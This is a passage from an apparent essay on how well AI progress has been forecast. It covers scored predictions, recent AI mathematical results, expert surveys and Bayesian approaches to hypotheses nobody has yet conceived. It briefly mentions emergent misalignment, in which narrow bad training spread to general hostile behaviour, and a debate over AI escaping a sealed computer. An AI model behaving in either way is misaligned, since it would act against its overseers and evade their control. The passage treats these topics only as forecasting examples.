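She judged that AI was reaching milestones across the categories 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics clearly furthest ahead. Her probabilities add up to five completed tasks by the end of December, so steady progress would have meant about three by mid-August, when 62% of the year had passed. The actual number was between two and five, depending on the three doubtful cases. This count alone does not establish that progress was faster than she predicted, so her estimate relies on how early AI completed some tasks and how close she thought it was to completing others.

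The score for mathematics depends on whether the prediction about a paper counts as met. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, and Cotra thought the prediction had been "beaten in spirit". But several people told her that AI could not yet explain its research well enough to write the paper alone. The Riemann proof does not resolve this, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude and published it as code. The average squared error of Cotra's two probabilities is 0.34 if both mathematics tasks count as met, and 0.04 if the harder one does not. Answering 50% to both would have given an error of 0.25.

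Progress was uneven, and wedding planning is one example. Cotra inferred that no AI had yet planned a wedding from start to finish, because people would pay for one that could and she would have heard about it. She expected weak reliability and judgment to cause trouble in a real project of that size. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

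### An exponent between 2 and 2.37

Mathematicians had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, so only the date and method of the proof surprised them. For matrix multiplication, AI produced a result that contradicted a common belief. The usual way to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, which are square grids of numbers, takes about $n^3$ operations. No method can use fewer than about $n^2$, because the answer alone contains $n^2$ numbers. Researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible value to be 2.

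Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 with a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with a million rows takes about $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ operations if the exponent is 2.37, $3 \times 10^{13}$ if it is 2.25 and $10^{12}$ if it is 2.

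It is unclear whether any forecaster had named a value between 2 and 2.37. The known results allowed every value in that range, so a forecaster who gave some probability to the whole range had included 9/4 among her hypotheses, even if she had never thought about that value specifically. A forecaster who considered only an exponent of exactly 2 had omitted 9/4.

Even a forecaster who included the whole range could have become more confident in 2. Suppose she gave 90% to exactly 2 and spread the other 10% evenly from 2 to 2.37. In October OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, which Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, set out for other researchers. The method ruled out every value above 2.25, and by Bayes' rule her probability for exactly 2 became

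$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times \frac{0.25}{0.37}} \approx 0.93$$

Her confidence in 2 would have risen from 90% to 93% a month before OpenAI released its proof of 9/4. This assumes she did not take the neatness of the fraction as a hint. Each faster method lowers the upper limit but is not evidence against 2. Only a proof of a higher lower limit, or perhaps a long failure to find faster methods, could have counted against it.

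### Missing hypothesis or low weight

People had often written about an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that forecasters gave the possibility the wrong weight rather than missing it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. The LEAP experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such problems by 2040, but most of them gave too little weight to an early date. The panelists who thought current kinds of AI could never do this work gave almost no weight to the possibility that turned out to be true, which in practice is close to leaving it out.

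One such surprise would be weak evidence of a bad forecast, but AI helped solve two Millennium problems in under three months. Metaculus forecasts implied a 9% chance of the first, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance of another by the end of the year. Someone who accepted both figures would have given the pair about a 1% chance.

Part of the error may have come from misjudging the mathematics rather than AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. If it can be completed, human mathematicians were also much closer to solving the problem than a median forecast of 2059 suggested. Häggström quotes Nate Soares's reply to people who say the problem was just easier than expected. Soares agrees, but says that much more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier to find than expected.

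Forecasters may have been more likely to miss the combination of abilities. Yudkowsky and Häggström treat the proof as a warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself rapidly. Williams raises the possibility that the necessary skill does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so an AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Cotra's August scores are consistent with that possibility, but forecasters had also considered it. Mayland had cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. He listed underestimating AI for this reason among the ways his forecast might fail.

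After the proof, traders raised their estimates for another Millennium problem, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In a real-money market, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, and traders put the chance of a verified answer within 37 days at 16%. Mowshowitz thought the original 5% was too low, but he called the jump an overreaction and considered 16% too high.

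## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The forecasts about Millennium problems failed in the most common way, with AI succeeding early at something forecasters had considered but thought unlikely. The table compares these forecasts with the other cases.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error | Way of missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early accounts of advanced AI (2008–2019) | Self-improving agents, emulated brains or many specialized services | One text-trained system that does many jobs | Wrong kind of system | Missing hypothesis |
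| Emergent misalignment (2025) | Researchers rated the idea highly surprising | Narrow bad training spread to general behavior | Wrong about behavior, not speed | Missing hypothesis for the field, wrong weight for those surveyed |
| Virology test (2025) | AI matches the top team after 2030 | It already had by April 2025 | Underestimate | Wrong weight |
| Novices in the laboratory (2025) | AI more than doubles their success | No measurable help | Overestimate | Wrong value, probably wrong measure |
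| Biological Anchors (2020) | Effective compute grows 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year | Underestimate | Wrong value |
| Hypermind contest (2021) | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Underestimate | Wrong weight |
| Persuasion tournament (2022) | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, depending on the group | Gold in July 2025 | Underestimate | Wrong weight or missing hypothesis |
| AI Digest survey (2025) | AI company revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Underestimate | Wrong value |
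| *AI 2027* (2025) | Superhuman AI most likely in 2027 | Progress in 2025 about 65% as fast as predicted | Overestimate so far | Not yet clear |
| Cotra's time horizon forecast (2026) | 24 hours by the end of the year | Probably much longer | Underestimate | Wrong value |
| AI Futures Project (August 2026) | Under 4% chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November | METR estimated a speed-up of that size | Underestimate, if METR is right | Wrong weight |
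| Millennium Prize problems (2025) | 10% chance of an AI solution by 2027 | Two solutions in 2026 | Underestimate | Wrong weight |

A wrong weight explains all or part of the error in six of the twelve rows, more than any other fault. That count partly reflects how people collect forecasts. Contest participants who are asked about Olympiad gold can misjudge the probability of that outcome but can't overlook it. They may still overlook the method that brings it about. Missing hypotheses are easier to find in open-ended accounts such as Drexler's, where the author had to think of the possibilities himself.

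Eight rows are underestimates of AI and two are overestimates. The eight are weaker evidence than they look, because most of them have the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models.

Errors measured in years were largest for the longest forecasts, partly because a date one year away can be too late by at most a year. Relative to the length of the forecast, the pattern is less clear. The Hypermind crowd expected a MATH score of about 50% after four years, and it took less than one. Lifland's first median date for Olympiad gold was 25 years away, and the gold took three. Some short forecasts also failed badly, including the AI Futures Project's forecast of August 2026.

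Many errors also cannot be detected yet. If a forecaster in 2025 predicts an event for 2060, its early arrival can prove her wrong at any time, but nobody can show that she expected it too soon until 2060 has passed. So far, recent long-range forecasts can therefore have been proven wrong only for underestimating AI progress.

### Scorecards that include the successes

People write more about forecasts that failed than about forecasts that came true, so we can't tell from a list of surprises how often forecasters are right. Measuring that requires scoring a whole set of predictions.

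In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high school essay. Each participant answered a random subset of the questions (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). In *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Alexander compared the median dates with what AI had done by 2023. AI had done six of the tasks before the median date and another six late or not at all.

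Levermore (2023) scored the probabilities from the same survey. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared error already applied to Cotra's predictions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that AI could do task $i$ by the deadline, and $o_i$ is 1 if it could and 0 if it could not. The researchers scored 0.21, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore estimated that they had expected AI to be able to do about 9 of the 32 tasks by early 2023, and he counted 10 that it could do. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 if every one had been 1.5 times shorter.

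The forecasts were good on average because two opposite errors roughly canceled out. The researchers overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated progress in text and programming. By Levermore's grades, AI had done only four of the eight tasks that they thought at least 50% likely by then, and the four failures were laundry folding and three video game tasks. AI had also done six tasks that they thought less likely, five of which involved language or code. The researchers underestimated progress in mathematics by much more, though nobody could see this in 2023. The survey's median date for AI proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066, but AI systems did this in 2026.

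### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and the answers were far less accurate. By the time Alexander checked them, AI had done nine of the tasks before the new median dates and none after. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT did five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, although the respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. They also thought AI would not play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, but a program had already reached that level in 2019.

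The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could have been late in 2023, and the absence of late tasks is uninformative. The eight very early tasks are evidence of error, because if respondents were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks would be expected ever to arrive before the date by which they gave a 10% chance of arrival.

Alexander suspects that respondents in both years tended to name a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who always says "in about six years" would have been right in 2016 about a task that AI did in 2022, but wrong if asked again in 2022. The data partly support this. Between the two surveys, the typical median date moved three years later, halfway between not moving and moving by the full six years between surveys. The 2016 survey may therefore have been accurate partly by luck. Its respondents' answers to larger questions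 also varied with the wording. The median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace's team asked about every occupation instead.

### Metaculus and two self-graded records

Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a Metaculus tournament with prize money, and analyzed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts did not systematically overestimate or underestimate progress. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock market value of technology companies.

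Some of these overestimates have little to do with AI. One hardware measure covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT had much effect. But the forecasters were badly overconfident when their forecasts were too high. In those cases, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. A calibrated forecaster would see results between those percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

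In the Metaculus data, accuracy was about the same for questions that resolved in under a year and questions that took about two years, but this doesn't show how accurate forecasts are over decades. A broader review, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, covered 152 AI questions and found that the site's forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attributes the misses to timing more than direction. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this took longer. Its predictions were most accurate about what companies would build and sell, and least accurate about investment and geopolitics. Because the report gave no probabilities, readers can't tell from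 the 48% hit rate whether it was overconfident. That rate would suggest overconfidence if the predictions had been given an 80% chance of coming true, but not if they had been given 20%.

Brundage's record as an individual researcher looks similar. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He did best where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a subfield seemed.

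These records suggest that forecasters underestimate AI on well-defined tests, especially of language and code, but often expect too much from robots and hardware, so they don't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate AI. The evidence on revenue is mixed, since the AI Digest respondents underestimated it in 2025, while the Metaculus crowd had slightly overestimated economic measures a few years earlier.

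### When forecasters expected too much

In 1955 the organizers of the Dartmouth conference proposed a two-month study of artificial intelligence by ten people. They thought the group could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including how machines might use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. *AI prediction case study 1* argues that this was a reasonable mistake. Computers could already do calculations that took people great skill, and nobody had yet described Moravec's paradox, so the organizers had no particular reason to think that understanding English would be harder. The Dartmouth plan shows that a missing hypothesis can also make a forecast too optimistic.

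In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced other early predictions to their sources. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

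Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate some of the most famous examples. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways. For example, it called Alan Turing "Ronald".

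A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better picture of ordinary opinion. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Their forecasts were much more cautious than the remembered predictions but still too optimistic. The median respondent was wrong, since 59% expected human-level AI by 2022.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, 15 of which had already passed. They found that predictions clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts did no better than non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, so some people, including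 Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. The clustering mostly remained after the correction, with 36% of the predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead.

If many people predict that human-level AI is a similar number of years away whenever they are asked, whether their predictions are too early or too late depends on when they answer. A forecaster who always said "in 25 years" would have predicted it for 1990 if asked in 1965, which was too early, and for 2045 if asked in 2020, which now looks too late. This habit could explain the failures of both the 1960s and the 2020s, but the evidence for it is only modest, since about a third of the predictions cluster around a similar number of years.

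Forecasts for driverless cars were a more recent overestimate. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in ride-hailing service by 2021, but it didn't. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists driverless cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). That month California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Driverless taxis are now a working business, years later than companies promised, but they still can't go everywhere a human driver can. Conversational companions arrived much sooner, with OpenAI releasing ChatGPT 19 months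 after Mitchell's paper.

### Why old forecasts are hard to judge

Holden Karnofsky reports on his blog Cold Takes that he and Muehlhauser searched widely for systematic evidence of how accurate past futurists were. Their main finding was that the futurists' accuracy is hard to judge.

One reason is that people remember and repeat striking failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a persistent pattern of experts underestimating AI, and gives only examples that seem to fit it. One of them does not fit, because Steinhardt's forecast of the MATH score for June 2023 was slightly too high. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) instead lists failed predictions about self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and simulations of the nervous system. A reader who saw only one of these lists would get the wrong idea of how forecasters usually err.

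Selection also affects who makes forecasts. AI Impacts thinks that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) similarly argues that people who answer survey questions about human-level AI probably already take the subject seriously. These effects would make the dates in published forecasts too early on average. They can't explain why the dates experts gave in 2022 were too late, but without them those dates might have been even later.

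Hindsight bias makes past outcomes look more predictable than they were, and people often misremember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. A forecaster who never considered a hypothesis can therefore later remember having considered it and given it too little weight. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls that in 2014 he thought of training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but assumed that experts had a good reason for not trying it. If he remembers correctly, he had considered an important part of the truth and given it too little weight. But he was recalling this after the event, so hindsight bias may have affected his memory.

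Further searching can also show that a hypothesis classed as missing had already been published. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* regretted that, as far as its writer knew, safety researchers had debated whether an advanced AI could escape from a sealed computer and overlooked the important possibility that companies might simply connect increasingly capable systems to the internet for profit. Kaj Sotala replied that he and a co-author had discussed those financial incentives in a 2015 paper. In 2018 he had published a diagram in which escape was only one of several ways for an AI to get out. Another commenter had bought the book containing the diagram but never noticed the chapter. The writer was therefore unaware of a hypothesis that others in the field had already described. The same could prove true of the two missing hypotheses in the table if someone finds an earlier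 document that describes them.

Vague predictions are also hard to score, because graders can reasonably disagree about whether they came true. The 2016 survey asked when AI would write an essay that earned high marks in a high school history class. Alexander counted this as achieved in 2023, exactly on the median date, while Levermore marked it as not yet achieved. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader gave one of GPT-3.5's essays "a 5 - maybe a 6", which was not quite a high mark. Levermore agreed that GPT-4 probably met the standard. When he changed his grades for two other tasks, the researchers' Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. This change of 0.02 is half their remaining advantage over answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25.

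Other predictions are too hedged to be proven wrong. Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass human intelligence within his lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016, but because he said "may", he was not strictly wrong. The State of AI Report's overall score is either 48% or 57%, depending on how partial hits are counted.

### AI models as forecasters of science

AI models can make thousands of forecasts under controlled conditions, which avoids some of these problems. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. For each advance, they wrote questions about whether and when it would happen, and which method would achieve it.

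The models were good at recognizing methods. GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79% of the time on advances from after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. But no model did better than 53% on whether an advance would happen, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. All six were overconfident on these questions. They also dated advances too late, with median errors ranging from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. They dated AI advances more accurately than advances in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

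The late dates are partly a result of the test's design. Wu and colleagues could ask only about advances that had already happened, so every true date was March 2026 or earlier. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of several advances is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, so her median date for each is five years away. If researchers test her only on the advances that came within two years, the average wait is one year, and her forecasts look four years too late even though she is perfectly calibrated. The same selection affects any list of AI surprises that includes advances that came early but leaves out those that have not yet come.

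The yes-or-no results are hard to interpret as well. GPT-5.4 scored about 49% on advances made after its training data ended and about 50% on earlier ones. If the questions were hard mainly because they required predicting the future, the model should have done much better on the earlier advances.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models some questions before the answers existed, which avoids the selection problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, they asked when the best score would reach 83%. A new Claude model reached that level the following month, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is a single question, but the error resembles those human forecasters made on benchmarks. Claude's dismissal of an early proof of the Riemann hypothesis also resembles those errors.

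AI models may share some human blind spots because they learn from human-written text, including years of cautious forecasts. Their knowledge also stops at a fixed date, so like the biosecurity experts, they may underestimate what AI can already do. But other errors differed between models. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to predict that advances would happen, while most of the others tended to predict that they would not.

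People also did better than one of the models, GPT-4o, when both had the same information. On 100 AI-related advances, participants were right about whether something would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and they dated the advances more accurately. But the participants answered after many of the events had taken place, and may have half-remembered some they did not consciously recognize. GPT-4o was also two years old by then, and Wu and colleagues did not compare people with any newer model.

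If newer models have the same tendencies, forecasters who rely on one model could all make the same error, and taking the median of their forecasts would not remove it.

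## Whether probability can be reserved for ideas nobody has had

A missing hypothesis explains at least part of the error in two of the twelve cases just compared, and perhaps in a third. A forecaster who expects this to happen again could reserve some probability for accounts of AI progress that nobody has thought of yet. The main difficulty is that nobody can derive predictions from an idea that nobody has had, so evidence can't count for or against it in the usual way.

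### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. A seminar handout by Konstantinou (2022), *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, calls this eliminative inference and says it pervades science. It can fail if the true theory is not among those considered. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" His example was light, which physicists had thought must be either particles or waves, and quantum theory later gave a different answer.

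In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford turned Duhem's doubt into an argument from history. One of his cases is Darwin, who thought that every part of a parent's body sheds particles that pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same hereditary material. Applied to AI forecasting, the argument runs as follows:

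1. Past forecasters repeatedly failed to think of the account that people later accepted.
2. Present forecasters are in a similar position.
3. The true account is therefore probably missing from forecasters' lists now.

The first premise is weaker for AI than for Stanford's examples, because most errors in the AI cases discussed earlier were wrong weights or wrong values. Compute-based models kept their basic form from Cotra to Crox and mainly needed new numbers. Some philosophers similarly reply to Stanford that the best-supported parts of old theories tend to survive. That reply is only partly convincing for AI forecasts, because a category as broad as "algorithmic progress" can survive almost any surprise.

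One objection to the second premise is that there are many more forecasters today than in 2019, and they have far more data. Another is that forecasters missed some ideas because they hadn't read published work, such as Sotala's on financial incentives. But forecasters are now trying to predict systems that may do most AI research themselves, and no past system provides data on that.

The step to the conclusion is also doubtful. Two or three cases out of twelve is 17% to 25%, well short of "probably", and even that figure is rough because the twelve cases are not a random sample. Mizrahi (2016), in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, argues that the same reasoning counts against Stanford's own view. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their views, so there is probably a serious objection to Stanford's that nobody has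 thought of.

Forecasters have one reason to worry more than scientists do about Stanford's unconceived alternatives, which fit the existing evidence about as well as the accepted theory. These alternatives do little harm to an engineer who uses the theory only where people have already tested it. But a forecaster has to go beyond the data, where accounts that agreed so far can diverge quickly, as the two time horizon curves did after month 16. The argument therefore supports reserving some probability for ideas nobody has had, especially in long forecasts, but it doesn't establish how much.

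### A reserve of 1%

The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists add a catch-all hypothesis to their list, meaning "none of the above". *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) defines a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to possible evidence. Under this definition, the catch-all differs from the other hypotheses because it contains every assignment of probabilities that no known theory produces. Nobody can therefore say how probable the evidence is if the catch-all is true, which Bayes' rule requires.

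Cotra avoided the problem by giving her catch-all a definite content, a compute requirement too large to meet this century. A forecaster who wants to cover all unknown accounts has to invent some content too. The forecaster in the earlier example compared a 30% beat rate (A) with a 50% one (B), and became almost certain of B when 18 of 20 releases beat the line. Suppose she had given 1% to a catch-all that treats every beat rate as equally likely, and split the other 99% evenly. The catch-all gives her exact record a probability of

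$$\int_0^1 r^{18}(1-r)^2\,dr = \frac{1}{3990}$$

B gives it 1 in 1,048,576, so the record is about 263 times as probable under the catch-all as under B. A's share is negligible, and the catch-all's posterior is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 263}{0.01 \times 263 + 0.495} \approx 0.84$$

Her forecast for the next release rises from 50% to 81%, much closer to the true 90%. Reserving 1% seems to have corrected most of her error, but the result depends on how she spread the catch-all's probability.

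| What the catch-all assumes | Posterior of the catch-all | Forecast for the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Every beat rate is equally likely | 84% | 81% |
| Only rates from 80% to 100% are possible | 96% | 87% |
| Only rates from 0% to 50% are possible | 0.1% | 50% |
| Every sequence of 20 results is equally likely | 2% | 50% |

Someone with no idea what to expect could reasonably choose either the top row or the bottom one. If every sequence is equally likely, each release has a 50% chance of beating the line whatever came before, so the catch-all makes the same predictions as B and its probability can't rise relative to B's. The result also depends on the size of the reserve. With the spread in the top row, a reserve of 0.1% would have risen to 34%, and one of 10% to 98%.

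A posterior of 84% on the catch-all means that probably neither of the two listed rates is right, but it does little to predict the next release. That prediction depends on a further assumption, that all releases share one unknown rate. If the 18 successes came from a new training method whose gains are now exhausted, the next few releases might rarely beat the line. The catch-all gives this possibility no probability, even though it is "something else" in the everyday sense.

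The catch-all can also lose probability when the evidence suggests that something is wrong, because it covers only the kind of alternative its author had already imagined. In the earlier record, ten releases fell below the line and then ten fell above it, a pattern that no fixed rate explains well. That record would lower the catch-all's probability from 1% to about 0.5%, because a spread over fixed rates predicts it worse than B does.

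### Leaving the number blank

Shimony advised against assigning a numerical probability to the catch-all hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn build on this in their "open-minded Bayesianism", which they illustrate with a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She thinks 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. These results favor a careless kitchen over a careful one by more than three million to one, although even a careless kitchen would produce them only about once in 3,000 visits. She then wonders whether her test strips are contaminated.

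In the standard account, this idea had a prior of zero, so no evidence can make it more probable. The open-minded account includes it in the catch-all, which had a positive but unstated prior. The inspector takes it out of the catch-all, gives it a prior as if she had thought of it before the tests, and works out how well it fits the results she already has. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The same procedure would let the AI forecaster add a 90% beat rate after seeing her 20 releases and find it about 1,570 times as probable as B.

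The philosopher John Earman used the term "shaving off" for giving a new theory some of the catch-all's probability, and he worried that later theories would get less and less. If a forecaster reserves 10% for the catch-all and each new theory takes half of what is left, the fifth gets only about 0.3%. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem by never stating how large the reserve is.

In return, they accept that the forecaster can state only relative and conditional beliefs. She can say how much more probable one listed account is than another, or what she would forecast if the truth were on her list. Sempere's example is Nate Silver's forecast that Biden would win, which was really conditional on a race between Biden and Trump.

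Someone who has to make a decision usually needs more than that. In the exam example from the beginning, three accounts gave a combined forecast of 42%. A reserve of 10% would put the forecaster's overall probability between 38% and 48%, depending on what the unknown accounts imply, and a reserve of 50% would put it between 21% and 71%. These limits hold only until evidence arrives, because nobody can say how the evidence should change the reserve. After the 20 releases, a reserve of 1% could have become anything from zero to over 99.99%.

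Another difficulty is that people can invent hypotheses to fit results they have already seen. A hypothesis made to fit the forecaster's exact sequence of 20 results gives that sequence a probability of one, more than 600 times its probability under the true rate of 90%. Ordinary Bayesians are guaranteed that their predictions will eventually match those of the true hypothesis once it is on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the original proposal loses this guarantee, because an endless supply of hypotheses that fit the past too closely can keep distorting the forecaster's predictions.

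The remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. This protects the forecaster from overfitting but makes her slower to change her mind. If she gave the 90% rate a probability of 1% when she added it, and B had nearly all the rest, she would need about 12 or 13 more releases before the two were equally probable. With yearly data, that would take more than a decade.

### How a growing list changes beliefs

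In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) derive a rule for how people revise their probabilities when they discover a possibility they were unaware of. They start from assumptions about how a consistent person would choose before and after the discovery. Under the rule, each old possibility loses the same fraction of its probability, so the ratios between them stay the same. If a forecaster holds three accounts at 60%, 30% and 10% and gives a fourth account 20%, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the fourth account should get.

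Karni and Vierø distinguish between discovering a new action, a new consequence, and a new link between a known action and a known consequence. Their example of a new link comes from Panama, where French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but gave no probability to the bowls causing it. Emergent misalignment was also the discovery of a new link, since researchers knew about insecure code and hostile AI before anyone connected them.

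Keeping the ratios fixed can look wrong. Suppose one account predicts a slowdown because developers will run out of text, and the forecaster then learns that reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning. She should lower that account's probability by more than the others', because it assumed that text was the limit. A defender of the rule could answer that she has learned a fact as well as an idea. She would lower every existing account's probability by the same proportion to make room for the idea, and then apply Bayes' rule to the fact. In practice people often learn both from the same announcement, and it is hard to say how much of a revision is due to each.

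People in the 2010 model always think their current list is complete, however often it has grown. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, removed this assumption by adding a consequence called "none of the above". Suppose a government can regulate AI or not, and considers two consequences for each choice, fast progress and slow progress. That gives four possible states of the world, each specifying what would follow from each choice. Adding "none of the above" raises the number of states to nine, and the government can fully describe only four of them.

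In this version, the reserve need not shrink as discoveries accumulate. Although mapping a new region of the Earth left less to find, discovering the structure of DNA raised many more questions than it answered, and could reasonably have made biologists think they knew less than they had supposed. This version describes AI since 2020 better than Earman's shrinking reserve does. A forecaster who added reasoning models to her list in 2024 had no obvious reason to think that fewer surprises remained.

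Karni and Vierø also let people attach a value to the unknown, so someone can fear or welcome it. But they infer both this value and the probability of a discovery from the choices a person makes. Their theory can show whether those choices are consistent, but not whether 5% or 30% is a sensible probability to reserve for the unknown.

Experience might help people reserve probability for ideas nobody has had. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson start from the observation that each person has seen only a tiny part of the world's history and can at best list possibilities in as much detail as the purpose requires. A new possibility always surprises the person who becomes aware of it, yet people seem to learn in which situations to expect such surprises. They ask how both can be true.

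This suggests that AI forecasters should set the reserve by subject, holding back more probability on how training affects a model's behavior than on next year's score on a familiar benchmark. A record of past surprises can show roughly how often the truth lies outside the listed hypotheses. It helps much less in working out what the catch-all contains, and the table of beat rates shows how much the forecast depends on that.

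### Choosing between plans under unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni draws the most pessimistic conclusion in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He writes for people who want to do the most good for everyone, including everyone in the far future, and who compare plans by their expected value. He argues that they have to include consequences they can't yet conceive of, which makes their estimates too imprecise to rank one strategy above another.

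Whether this follows depends on how the unknown effects are related. Suppose two AI safety programs have foreseen benefits of 10 and 8 units, and the unforeseen effects of each could be anywhere from −50 to 50. If those effects are unrelated, the two-unit advantage is too small to justify a preference. If both programs would have the same unforeseen effects, the first program is better whatever those effects are. DiGiovanni accepts that imprecise values can sometimes be compared, just as people know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing either height, but he denies that altruists know enough to make such comparisons for effects on the whole future.

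One objection is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the balance is different from knowing that it is zero. Other critics reject imprecise probabilities and hold that a rational person always has one exact probability, however poorly supported. On that view, the plans can always be ranked, but the ranking may depend on a probability the person has little reason to prefer to nearby values.

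DiGiovanni would trust an intuitive comparison where people understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. Forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead come much closer to meeting these conditions than plans for the far future do. They are also easier because the possible answers are fixed. A model will either pass an exam within three years or not, so a hypothesis nobody has thought of can change the probability of a pass but can't add an outcome the forecaster missed.

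### The grain of truth

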